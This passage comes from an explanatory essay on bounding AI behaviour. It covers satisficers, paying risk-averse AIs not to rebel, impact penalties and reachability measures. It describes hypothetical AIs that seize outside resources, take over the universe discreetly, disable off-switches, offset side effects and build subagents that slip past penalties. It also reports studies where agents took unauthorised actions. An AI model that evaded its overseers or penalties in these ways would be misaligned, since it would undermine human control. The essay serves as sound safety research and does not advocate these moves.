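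Much of the argument was about what "satisficer" means. A satisficer in Armstrong's sense cares whether $\mathbb{E}[n]$ has reached 9, where $n$ is the number of paperclips, while an AI with a capped utility function maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(n, 9)]$. Suppose both are offered a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of winning $10^{101}$ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. The capped AI would much rather make nine paperclips, because the gamble's expected utility is only $9 \times 10^{-100}$. The capped AI avoids absurd gambles, but it is still a maximiser and would use more resources to gain extra certainty.

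An easy target doesn't rule out extreme plans. If the garden AI accepts anything above 98 per cent, its goal gives it no reason to choose between diverting the stream and dismantling the solar system to get 99.999 per cent. One commenter observed that exact ties are rare for a maximiser but common for a satisficer, so a satisficer's behaviour depends heavily on how it breaks them. Another suggested that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, perhaps because it couldn't rewrite itself. A rule that it should take the plan using the fewest resources would help, but the designers would need the meter again. More hopefully, a commenter thought a satisficer might keep its demands modest because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.

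### Goals that can be met exactly

Learning algorithms that satisfice already exist for simple problems. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among actions whose average payoffs it has to discover. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on an algorithm that stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the underlying rule. If $n_i$ of the agent's $N$ trials went to action $i$, whose average payoff so far is $m_i$, and the target is $S$, the value of the action is

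$$\frac{n_i}{N}\,(m_i - S)$$

Suppose an agent has spent 80 per cent of its trials on action A, with an average payoff of 0.6, and the rest on action B, with an average of 0.5. With a target of 0.55, A is worth 0.04 and B is worth −0.01, so the agent stays with A. With a target of 0.9, A is worth −0.24 and B is worth −0.08, so it switches to B. After enough trials of B with payoffs below the target, it will switch back to A. The 2026 paper found that exploration doesn't settle when the target is too high, and examined adjusting the target to fit what the agent observes. A garden AI with an unattainable target might similarly keep looking for new actions to try. The paper's agents, though, choose from a fixed set of actions and can't acquire more.

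A satisficer wants at least a certain amount, so it has no objection to a plan that produces vastly more. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise an objective function, studies agents that try to make the expected total exactly equal to a target $E$. If the best and worst possible plans have expected totals of $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$, the agent can succeed exactly when

$$V_{\min} \le E \le V_{\max}$$

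In the easy proof, the agent follows the best plan with probability $(E - V_{\min})/(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$ and the worst plan otherwise. The project's researchers point out that this would be a catastrophic way to act. An AI that had to restore the Earth's average temperature could achieve exactly the right expected temperature by tossing a weighted coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

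Their actual algorithm chooses less extreme actions at each step. In one of their examples, an agent wants five apples on average and can walk to a market that sells them in packs of three. It can meet this target by buying two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3. Many plans usually meet a target exactly, so the designers can select a safe one. For the garden AI, however, fixing the number of roses does not fix the amount of water used. It could grow exactly 100 roses with rain barrels or with every river in the county, and it would prefer the barrels only if it had some further rule about safety.

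Homeostatic goals are similar, but the AI loses utility when a variable is above or below its target. An AI that wants the garden at 20 °C gains nothing by making it hotter than that. But it can still gain by making a cold spell slightly less likely, so it has a reason to use more resources to make success more certain.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose making AIs value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel, because a modest payment would be worth more to it than a risky attempt to seize everything.

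They recommend a particular utility function, known as constant absolute risk aversion:

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

This has the same shape as the model of the 100-dollar AI, with $\alpha = 1$ and different constants. The shape comes from different places. Thornley and MacAskill would train an AI to value resources this way, while the 100-dollar AI does so because it has less and less use for them. For the purpose of making a deal, this makes no difference. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability $p$ and removes practically all the remaining risk, while a failed one leaves the AI with no outside resources but does it no other harm. The AI would accept a payment of $y$ units instead if

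$$y \ge \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)$$

A rebellion with an even chance of success is worth 0.7 units, and one with a 99.9 per cent chance is worth 6.9. If risk fell as $1/(1+x)$, these amounts would be 1 and 999 units. In both cases, the AI has to trust people to hand over the agreed amount.

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can acquire such preferences. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to astronomically large ones, since nobody can train an AI with real stakes of that size. It carried over partially. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the desired character in twelve short "constitutions", with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then trained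 four models of between 9 and 31 billion parameters to answer as if the text were in their prompts.

The researchers set $\alpha$ at 0.01 per dollar, which makes a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars worth about as much as a guaranteed 38 dollars. The training made the models considerably more risk-averse, more easily in the Gemma family than in the Qwen family. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best-trained Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent correct choices, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on gambles. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable bet in a test where the bets were close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was unintended.

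Most of these tests asked models what they would do with imaginary money, so they are weak evidence about how a capable AI would treat real resources. A risk-averse AI also prefers more to less. It would take the stream if it could do so without giving anything up or endangering itself, and its risk aversion would only mean that a smaller offer could persuade it not to.

Forethought, the research organisation that published Thornley and MacAskill's report, accepts that the bargain won't work with AIs that are almost certain to succeed if they rebel. In the formula, the payment grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A reader of its newsletter worried that paying weaker AIs would also remove the warning that failed rebellions give, because only AIs strong enough to win would still rebel. The reply was that an AI could give the warning itself by accepting payment for compelling evidence that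 it or other AIs had bad goals.

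## Penalising effects on the outside

The garden AI diverts the farm's stream because it is indifferent to the farm. Designers could address this with an impact penalty, which subtracts from an agent's utility in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or what can be achieved in it. Unlike a penalty on resource use, an impact penalty also covers harm that doesn't come from the AI's own use of resources, such as the damage from machines that escape from the garden and consume the county.

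The AI's use of the outside rests on five premises, and the penalty removes premise (4), that nothing in the AI's goal or situation counts against taking what it could use. The stream is still useful and the AI is still a maximiser, but ruining the farm now lowers its utility. Strictly speaking, the penalty also removes premise (1), because the AI's total utility no longer depends only on the garden.

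The penalty is attractive because the designers don't have to list everything people value outside the wall. They only have to define "change".

### A future with the AI and a future without it

Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* begins with an unrestrained superintelligent AI. If it wants paperclips, that is the most important fact anyone can know about the future, and who becomes the next American president hardly matters by comparison. Conversely, Armstrong argues, if an AI has little impact, the world should look much the same with or without it.

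An AI that is already running would have to imagine its own absence to make this comparison. To avoid that, Armstrong split the AI in two. A "master" AI can only write the program for a "disciple" AI. The program then passes through a random event $X$. If $X=1$, the program arrives and the disciple runs. If $X=0$, the event erases the program and the disciple never runs. The master compares these two futures, and it exists in both.

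Armstrong worked out an example in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013). A box contains the master, the disciple's hardware, some useful tools and an antimatter bomb. After 30 minutes, $X$ delivers or erases the program with equal probability. After an hour, the bomb destroys everything in the box, and a cloud of chaotic antimatter gas around it scrambles any remaining traces. The box and the cloud are meant to ensure that a paperclip made inside the box has no predictable effect on anything later. They are not meant to contain the AI, which Armstrong assumed could easily escape and spread across the universe.

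The designers also choose a zone $F$, the part of space and time that should turn out much the same whatever $X$ does. It could be everything from two hours after the start, or everything in the universe except the box and its cloud during the experiment. Let $w_F$ be the part of a possible history $w$ that lies in $F$, and let $R$ now stand for the penalty. Each history contributes

$$R(w) = \big|\,P(w_F \mid X=1) - P(w_F \mid X=0)\,\big|$$

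where the probabilities are the master's own estimates. Adding these contributions over all histories, with suitable weights, gives the total penalty $R$. The master maximises $U - R$, where $U$ is 1 if the disciple makes at least one paperclip and 0 if it makes none.

If $F$ is everything except the box and its cloud, the design resembles the bounded-area proposal in that both AIs have a goal about a small place. But the garden AI is indifferent to everything else, while Armstrong's AI wants everything else to go as it would have gone without the disciple, which still allows for change. If a farmer is about to build a barn, the barn appears in both futures and adds nothing to the penalty, so the AI has no reason to stop him. His water use also appears in both, so the AI no longer has the motive to attack neighbours that came from penalising all water use in the county.

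The garden AI could have such a penalty too. Suppose a flourishing garden is worth 1, so that using the rain barrels has an expected utility of 0.90 and diverting the stream has 0.99. The farm has a 95 per cent chance of survival if the AI does nothing or uses the barrels, and 5 per cent if it diverts the stream. If the penalty is the largest change in any probability compared with doing nothing, it is 0 for using the barrels and 0.90 for diverting the stream. Subtracting it leaves 0.90 for the barrels and 0.09 for the stream.

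This example groups together all the histories in which the farm survives. Without such grouping, the penalty is useless, because an exact history either contains a working disciple or doesn't, and so has almost no chance of occurring under one of the two values of $X$. One paperclip would then incur as large a penalty as a conquered galaxy. Armstrong suggested grouping histories that agree on a very long list of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and ticket prices for travelling circuses. He conceded that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping them all steady, but each new measurement would make this harder.

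### How large the penalty has to be

The master can write three main kinds of disciple: one that does nothing, one that makes a paperclip or two, and one that takes over the universe to be sure of its paperclip. Suppose the modest disciple has a 0.999 chance of success and the conquering one has a 0.99999 chance. The master prefers the modest disciple if

$$0.999 - R_{\text{local}} > 0.99999 - R_{\text{takeover}}$$

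which means that $R_{\text{takeover}} - R_{\text{local}}$ must exceed 0.00099. Any larger difference in penalty tips the choice, so the designers don't need to work out how bad a takeover would be. This depends on the cap on $U$. A paperclip maximiser without a cap could gain an astronomical number of paperclips from a takeover, and the penalty would have to outweigh them all.

The penalty for the modest disciple must also be below 0.999, or the master will write no program. Armstrong saw this as a safety feature, because an AI cleverer than its designers expected would foresee more of its own effects, calculate a larger penalty and be more likely to do nothing.

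A reader proposed another way to discourage the AI from using the outside. The AI would imagine its box joined to a world it could not communicate with, and its score would be twice its expected success in that imaginary world minus its expected success in the real one. The reader then noticed that this rewards the AI for failing in the real world. An AI that succeeds in both worlds scores 1, but one that succeeds in the imaginary world and drops a meteor on itself in the real one scores almost 2.

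### Sneezes and hurricanes

Yudkowsky thought the penalty itself would be dangerous. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he argued that even tiny effects spread until they change the whole future, so the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them. Giving an AI a huge penalty over the entire world seemed to him "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

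Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, shared the pessimism but rejected this argument. The AI can always do nothing, which gives it a utility of 0 and a penalty of 0. Since $U$ is at most 1, the AI will not choose any plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a measure that gives a nanotechnology campaign a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan a penalty smaller than its utility.

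Yudkowsky replied with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a certain computer program ever halts, and the AI answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can manage.

Christiano answered that the penalty compares probabilities, and that the sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. He suggested a model in which many small events each reverse the outcome, so that a hurricane occurs only if an odd number of them happen. If the AI gives the other events probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and they are independent, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by

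$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} |2p_i - 1|$$

If there are 20 other events and the AI is 90 per cent sure about each, this is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.012. With 100 such events it is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and if even one event is a fair coin toss, it is exactly zero. The sneeze may have stopped the hurricane, but the AI could not have predicted this. Armstrong's post similarly argues that the AI should estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract. If it estimated the difference between the two actual worlds, it would always expect a large one, such as a hurricane in a different place.

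A reader called wedrifid then found an example without chaos. In it, the answer to the question about the program settles a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI foresees all of this, and also that refusing to answer would show the researchers how important the question was. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that his own example would have involved a researcher who leaves a partner because of the answer, and an AI that does everything it can to reunite them.

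Christiano's version would avoid this by counting only the first hour. During that hour, the operators destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read only after the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether this differed from an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a short output and runs on a computer that somebody then blows up. Christiano said the penalty was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box. He had continued the argument only to show that butterfly effects were not the problem, and he was more doubtful than Armstrong that a penalty could let an AI perform useful tasks.

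Christiano was right about chaos, but wedrifid's example shows that predictable effects are a separate problem. As he argued, the option of doing nothing still limits the danger, if it really incurs no penalty. Armstrong's master can ensure that it doesn't by writing an empty program, because the future is then the same whatever $X$ does. In a design that compares the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, doing nothing might still incur a penalty, since people may react to an AI that refuses to work. Even in Armstrong's design, an AI that foresees the new source of energy would probably stay silent, and its owners would never get their answer.

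### Cover-ups and the dial

In the comments on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, the reader CCC pointed out that whether the disciple had made a paperclip could still be known after the explosion in Armstrong's box. News of a success might encourage more AI research and so change the future. The disciple would therefore have a reason to disable any sensors, or to wait until the last few seconds and then rush to make one paperclip. CCC thought this was a fairly innocuous way for an AI to fail.

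Another commenter suggested a worse scenario, in which the disciple could make the paperclip and then very carefully take over the universe so that nobody ever learned about the paperclip or the takeover. A larger penalty would make this less likely, but it would also make the disciple less likely to make the paperclip honestly.

Armstrong replied that the probabilities are the AI's own, and that the AI would know it had taken over even if nobody else did, so a discreet takeover would incur as large a penalty as a blatant one. The commenter doubted this, because a measure that gives a low penalty to a harmless paperclip might also give a lower penalty to a world that looks almost unchanged. Whether it does depends on how the measure adds up the differences, which Armstrong had not fully specified. But he had also assumed that nobody would observe the AI or be likely to detect the paperclip.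 The AI then has very little to cover up, though the difficulty returns when people want to keep what it makes.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the AI's capped goal and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They compared the actual world with one in which the AI was never successfully switched on. One of their measures groups worlds by billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest change in the probability of any group.

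Designers could start with a very large $\mu$, so that the AI does nothing, and turn it down until the AI begins to work. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that this might not be safe. The designers could lower $\mu$ a million times without any result, and then go straight from inactivity to disaster on the next step. The numbers from the paperclip example show how. The AI chooses the local plan only if

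$$\frac{0.00099}{R_{\text{takeover}} - R_{\text{local}}} < \mu < \frac{0.999}{R_{\text{local}}}$$

| Penalty for the local plan | Penalty for a takeover | Values of $\mu$ that give the local plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0011 to 9.99 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.99 to 1 |
| 0.9995 | 1 | None |

The last two rows describe a realistic worry. The penalty is the largest change in a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and news that an advanced AI had done something might bring it close to 1 by itself. A takeover could then add almost nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly wrote that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, and that this might affect economic policy or the future of AI.

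The simplest way to exempt the effects people want is to leave the AI's message out of the penalty. This still discourages the AI from acting in other ways, but it doesn't make the message safe. In a more careful version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector would choose one if the AI were off. If the chosen stock later outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. Without the AI, the announcement would have a one in a thousand chance of happening, so the AI makes likely something that could have happened anyway.

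Their strangest example uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off, where the laser would miss and nothing much would change. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement would fail if Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other.

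Another weakness is that the penalty depends on the AI's own probability estimates. A commenter in 2013 pointed out that an AI might alter the part of itself that makes these estimates to make every probability zero. It could then optimise the universe without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein argued that an AI committed to low impact should want to preserve that commitment, but did not find this fully reassuring.

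### Counting what remains reachable

Later researchers measured what an agent makes impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to distinguish an agent that moves a vase from one that breaks it. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. If the agent needs $N$ steps to get from $x$ to $y$ by the best route, then $\rho(x,y)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1. States that it can never reach count as 0. If the agent is in state $s$ and the baseline, the state used for comparison, is $s'$, the penalty is

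$$d(s,s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(\rho(s',x) - \rho(s,x),\ 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. The agent therefore loses utility in proportion to the average loss of reachability.

An older measure considered only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. That measure gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that had broken one would have no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability does better. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and each vase is either whole or broken. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking two makes three quarters unreachable, for 0.75. Breaking $k$ vases gives

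$$d = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

The tenth vase still adds only about 0.001, so even this measure gives little protection to the last vases in the shop.

Krakovna and colleagues separated the measure of change from the choice of baseline and tested several combinations on gridworlds. These are simple environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. In another, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks.

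| Baseline | The comparison world | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | The agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the diner eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects unless the agent also predicts what follows |

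The sushi example shows interference. The garden AI would interfere in the same way if it stopped a farmer from harvesting his wheat because the field was full when the AI started. Putting the vase back is an example of offsetting. Yudkowsky's AI offsets on a larger scale when it destroys Florida to make up for the missing hurricane.

The researchers tuned the penalty's strength separately for each environment, trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. On two of the grids, a badly chosen penalty did worse than no penalty. On the sushi grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. On the vase grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0 when states that took longer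 to reach counted as less reachable. Relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline did well on both grids and on a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

Even stepwise inaction needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill anyway, so the AI incurs no penalty for spilling it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) explains that a baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe, so that the AI does not count other people's actions as its own. The paper leaves the choice of baseline to future work.

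### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never pursues. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect under extra goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is

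$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, including, the designers hope, whatever goal they should have given the agent in the first place.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent that expected somebody to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty. Counting gains is promising for the garden AI, because acquiring outside resources would also make it better at the extra goals and so raise the penalty. But the method measures only what the AI itself could do, so there is no penalty if the farmer loses his livelihood and the AI's abilities stay the same.

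Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds. In each, the agent had to avoid a different side effect: trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, saving a vase and then putting it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent could earn 1 point for its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it couldn't see the loss. The standard setting used 30 random extra goals, but five were enough on the crate grid, which suggests that actions that damage one goal tend to damage many others.

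The agent that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with later points discounted by the standard factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 points in total. But if the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, which is worth 249 points. The penalty before scaling is the difference between these values, so it is 1 instead of 250. One remedy is to compare what would happen over several further steps of inaction.

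When the penalty was too strong ($\lambda > 1$), the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of the extra goals. The fraction in the formula was then exactly 1, so the reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$, which was negative.

These grids have only dozens of states, while *SafeLife*, a harder test based on the Game of Life, has billions. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes its first agents as "performant but not safe", because they completed their tasks but caused large side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single extra goal that a small neural network had derived from random exploration. They measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, which were irrelevant to its task.

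| Task | Side effects compared with an unpenalised agent | Reward compared with an unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a simple level | 27.8 per cent | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39 per cent | 111 per cent |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63 per cent | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75 per cent | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects on the last two tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent stopped moving altogether when the researchers made the penalty strong enough.

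The results are encouraging about preventing accidental side effects. They provide little evidence about a superhuman AI, because none of these agents could have planned a cover-up or built another agent to do its work.

### The subagent problem

Attainable utility preservation may fail if the AI can build a helper, or subagent. Suppose the garden AI builds a robot that will do anything for the roses. The robot diverts the stream, occupies the farm and takes whatever else it needs. It also keeps the AI locked in a shed, with just enough access to tools that the AI could achieve each extra goal as well as if it had never built the robot. The differences in the formula are then close to zero, even though the robot may control the county.

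Predicting delayed effects does not solve this, because the robot's job includes keeping the AI's future abilities at the right level. The designers could count the robot's abilities as the AI's own, but they would need a definition of a subagent that includes robots, hired workers and persuaded politicians, and excludes people who would have acted the same way anyway. The 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard* links back to *The mathematics of reduced impact*.

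Armstrong's original penalty is less vulnerable, since the robot's effects on the world appear in the future where $X=1$, whoever causes them. The disciple is itself a subagent. But his method requires the AI to predict and compare entire futures, and it has the problems with news and cover-ups. Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They thought the designers could make the AIs indifferent to one another's output, but called this a patch.

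### Penalties for language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used parts of these ideas in work with other aims. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) concerns corrigibility, which means accepting human correction, including being switched off. In one of its proofs, the corrigible agent proposes an action, sends its overseer a truthful "minimum-impact message" and waits for permission. The careless overseer always says yes. Acting is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1, so the agent does harm while obeying every rule. In the other half of the proof, an agent disables its off-switch and does some good. Corrigibility is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for benefit, and a low-impact message does not change this.

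*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with reviewers' scores and adjusting the penalty after each action according to the harm the action caused. In a text adventure, the agent without a penalty had an ethical violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average reward of 54. A moderate penalty reduced the rate to 12.7 per cent with almost no change in reward, but reducing the rate to 6.2 per cent lowered the reward to 39.5. The method controls an average over many actions, and Overman and Bayati say that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, a category that would include a takeover.

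Unwanted side effects are common enough in such agents to measure directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 per cent on tasks with ambiguous instructions. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent still included an unauthorised change.

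Penalties can reduce such harm, but they may also make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harm to that team reduced the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Unlike Armstrong's penalty, this one specifies whom it is meant to protect.

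### Whether a penalty can be neutral and useful

A value-neutral penalty applies to a rescue just as it does to a disaster. Suppose a drought has left the farm with a 5 per cent chance of survival, and the garden AI could raise this to 95 per cent by sending water. This would change the probability by 0.90, as much as ruining a healthy farm did, so the AI would keep the water even if the garden had no use for it.

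Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that people want a low negative impact, but said that nobody can define all the negative effects in advance. They thought the desired effects would be easier to define, so they exempted a good stock tip or a deflected asteroid from the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Both remedies put some human values back into the design. One commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* was becoming pessimistic about finding any workable definition of "different" simpler than a model of what people don't want, but still put the chance of finding one above 20 per cent.

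The garden AI needs fewer exemptions than most because its task doesn't include improving anything beyond the wall, whereas an AI meant to cure cancer has to change the world. If rain barrels and good soil are enough, a neutral penalty could protect the farm without making the roses much worse. But the penalty would also apply to the effects of the garden's success on visitors, rival gardeners and nearby house prices. If these effects were large enough, the AI would prefer a slightly worse garden that attracted no attention.

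## Limiting what the AI can influence

An impact penalty gives the garden AI a reason to leave the farm alone. Other repairs leave the AI's goal unchanged and try to block the route by which the outside could help the garden. When the AI diverts the stream, it affects something beyond the wall, and that effect returns to the garden as water. If designers blocked the outward effect, the AI could not get the water, so premise (3) would be false. If they blocked the return, the stream could not help the roses, so premise (2) would be false. Either way, a maximiser that cares only about the garden would have no use for the stream.

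### One area and one air molecule

The player in *The Friendly AI Game* who worried about France and GPS added three other rules to the limit on the AI's sphere of influence. The AI would not make another AI, and requiring all computing to happen in one physical place might ensure this. There would be an upper limit on the space that all the AIs in the area could occupy. If the AI made another AI anyway, it would have to copy the rules into it unaltered.

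Another commenter replied that moving even one air molecule has effects that spread everywhere, and asked how the rule would separate the outside effects that matter from those that don't.

If the rule counts every effect, the AI is not allowed to do anything, since even a computer that is only thinking gives off heat. A workable rule has to ignore some effects. Suppose the AI looks after its roses in the ordinary way, and this has four effects beyond the wall.

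| Effect outside the garden | If every effect counts | If only predictable effects count | If only effects that help the garden count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporating water changes next month's weather | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| The scent of roses reaches the neighbours | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Fertiliser seeps into the stream and kills the farmer's fish | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
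| A supplier delivers manure that the AI ordered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Counting only predictable effects solves the problem of the air molecule, for the reason Christiano gave in the dispute about sneezes and hurricanes, but it still forbids the scent. The designers could exempt small effects, but then they would need a way to measure an effect's size, which is the problem that impact penalties are meant to solve.

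A rule that counts only effects that help the garden targets ciphergoth's factory directly and doesn't require measuring the size of effects. However, it ignores the deaths of the fish, because those deaths don't help the roses.

### Making the outside useless

People in these discussions suggested several ways to keep the AI from benefiting from effects outside the region. One was the 2012 rule against trusting computations run there. A critic in that discussion still thought the design very dangerous because the AI would have no incentive to preserve anything outside the region.

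The rule might not remove the motive to build computers outside, because many solutions are much easier to check than to find. Suppose an outside computer searches through the $10^{100}$ possible layouts for the garden and proposes one. The AI can evaluate that layout on a computer inside the wall, so it doesn't have to trust the outside one. A stricter rule would make the AI disregard even suggestions from outside computers, but then it would also have to disregard weather forecasts computed outside.

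An AI that was certain nothing existed outside its region would not look there for help at all. The player who wanted to run an AI in a simulated grid relied on this. The AI's prior, which is the set of probabilities it starts with, would give the grid a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after some evidence $E$ is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

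so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there.

One critic thought the AI would treat whatever it found as part of the grid. It might affect the real world while believing it had discovered an odd property of the grid, much as people use quantum mechanics without thinking they are leaving their universe. The proposer answered that this objection applied to a different prior, "the universe I observe is all that exists", which nobody knows how to write down. The proposed prior was that one particular mathematical structure is all that exists. Programmers can write this prior down exactly, and it assigns zero probability to odd properties. Another critic expected the AI to invent theories with unobservable parts that happened to resemble our world. The proposer saw no reason why it would, since it could know the grid's complete initial state from the start.

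These answers work as long as the computer follows the grid's rules perfectly. If a cosmic ray changes a cell, the AI sees something it had assigned zero probability. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero for every hypothesis, so it gives no answer. The prior alone therefore doesn't determine what the AI would do, and the player who expected it to deduce a larger universe must have assumed that it would reason in some other way.

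An AI with this prior would also have few uses. It could look for short proofs or fast algorithms, but one critic pointed out that it could not translate a book into Finnish, because it would know nothing about the real world. Another asked why anyone would prefer it to an ordinary theorem prover. The proposer argued that a simulated world gives "actions" and "utility functions" a precise meaning, and that an AI there could improve itself. These advantages would not help an AI tend a real garden, because an AI that believed in nothing beyond the garden wall could not account for rain.

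The commenter who suggested an imaginary outside under *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* let the AI keep accurate beliefs and changed its objective instead:

$$U' = 2\,E(U \text{ in the patchwork world}) - E(U \text{ in the real world})$$

The patchwork world is the AI's region joined to the imaginary outside. A flourishing garden is still worth 1. The rain barrels work equally well in both worlds, so they score $2 \times 0.90 - 0.90 = 0.90$. Diverting the stream brings no water in the patchwork world, where the garden still depends on the barrels, so it scores $2 \times 0.90 - 0.99 = 0.81$. So far the formula works as the commenter intended.

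The meteor that the commenter went on to imagine has an equivalent here. If the AI arranges for the stream to flood the real garden and kill every rose, it scores $2 \times 0.90 - 0 = 1.80$. The AI now has a strong reason to use the outside, but as a weapon against its own region. Changing the numbers doesn't help. Write the formula as

$$U' = (1+k)\,E(U \text{ in the patchwork world}) - k\,E(U \text{ in the real world})$$

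A plan that succeeds with probability $q$ in both worlds scores $q$. If $k$ is positive, adding the flood raises the score to $(1+k)q$.

The subtraction causes the problem, and the designers could remove it by setting $k = 0$. The AI would then maximise only its success in the patchwork world. The barrels, the stream and the flood would all score 0.90, so even a slight disadvantage to digging would make the AI choose the barrels. Later researchers developed a more careful version of this idea.

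### A world in two halves

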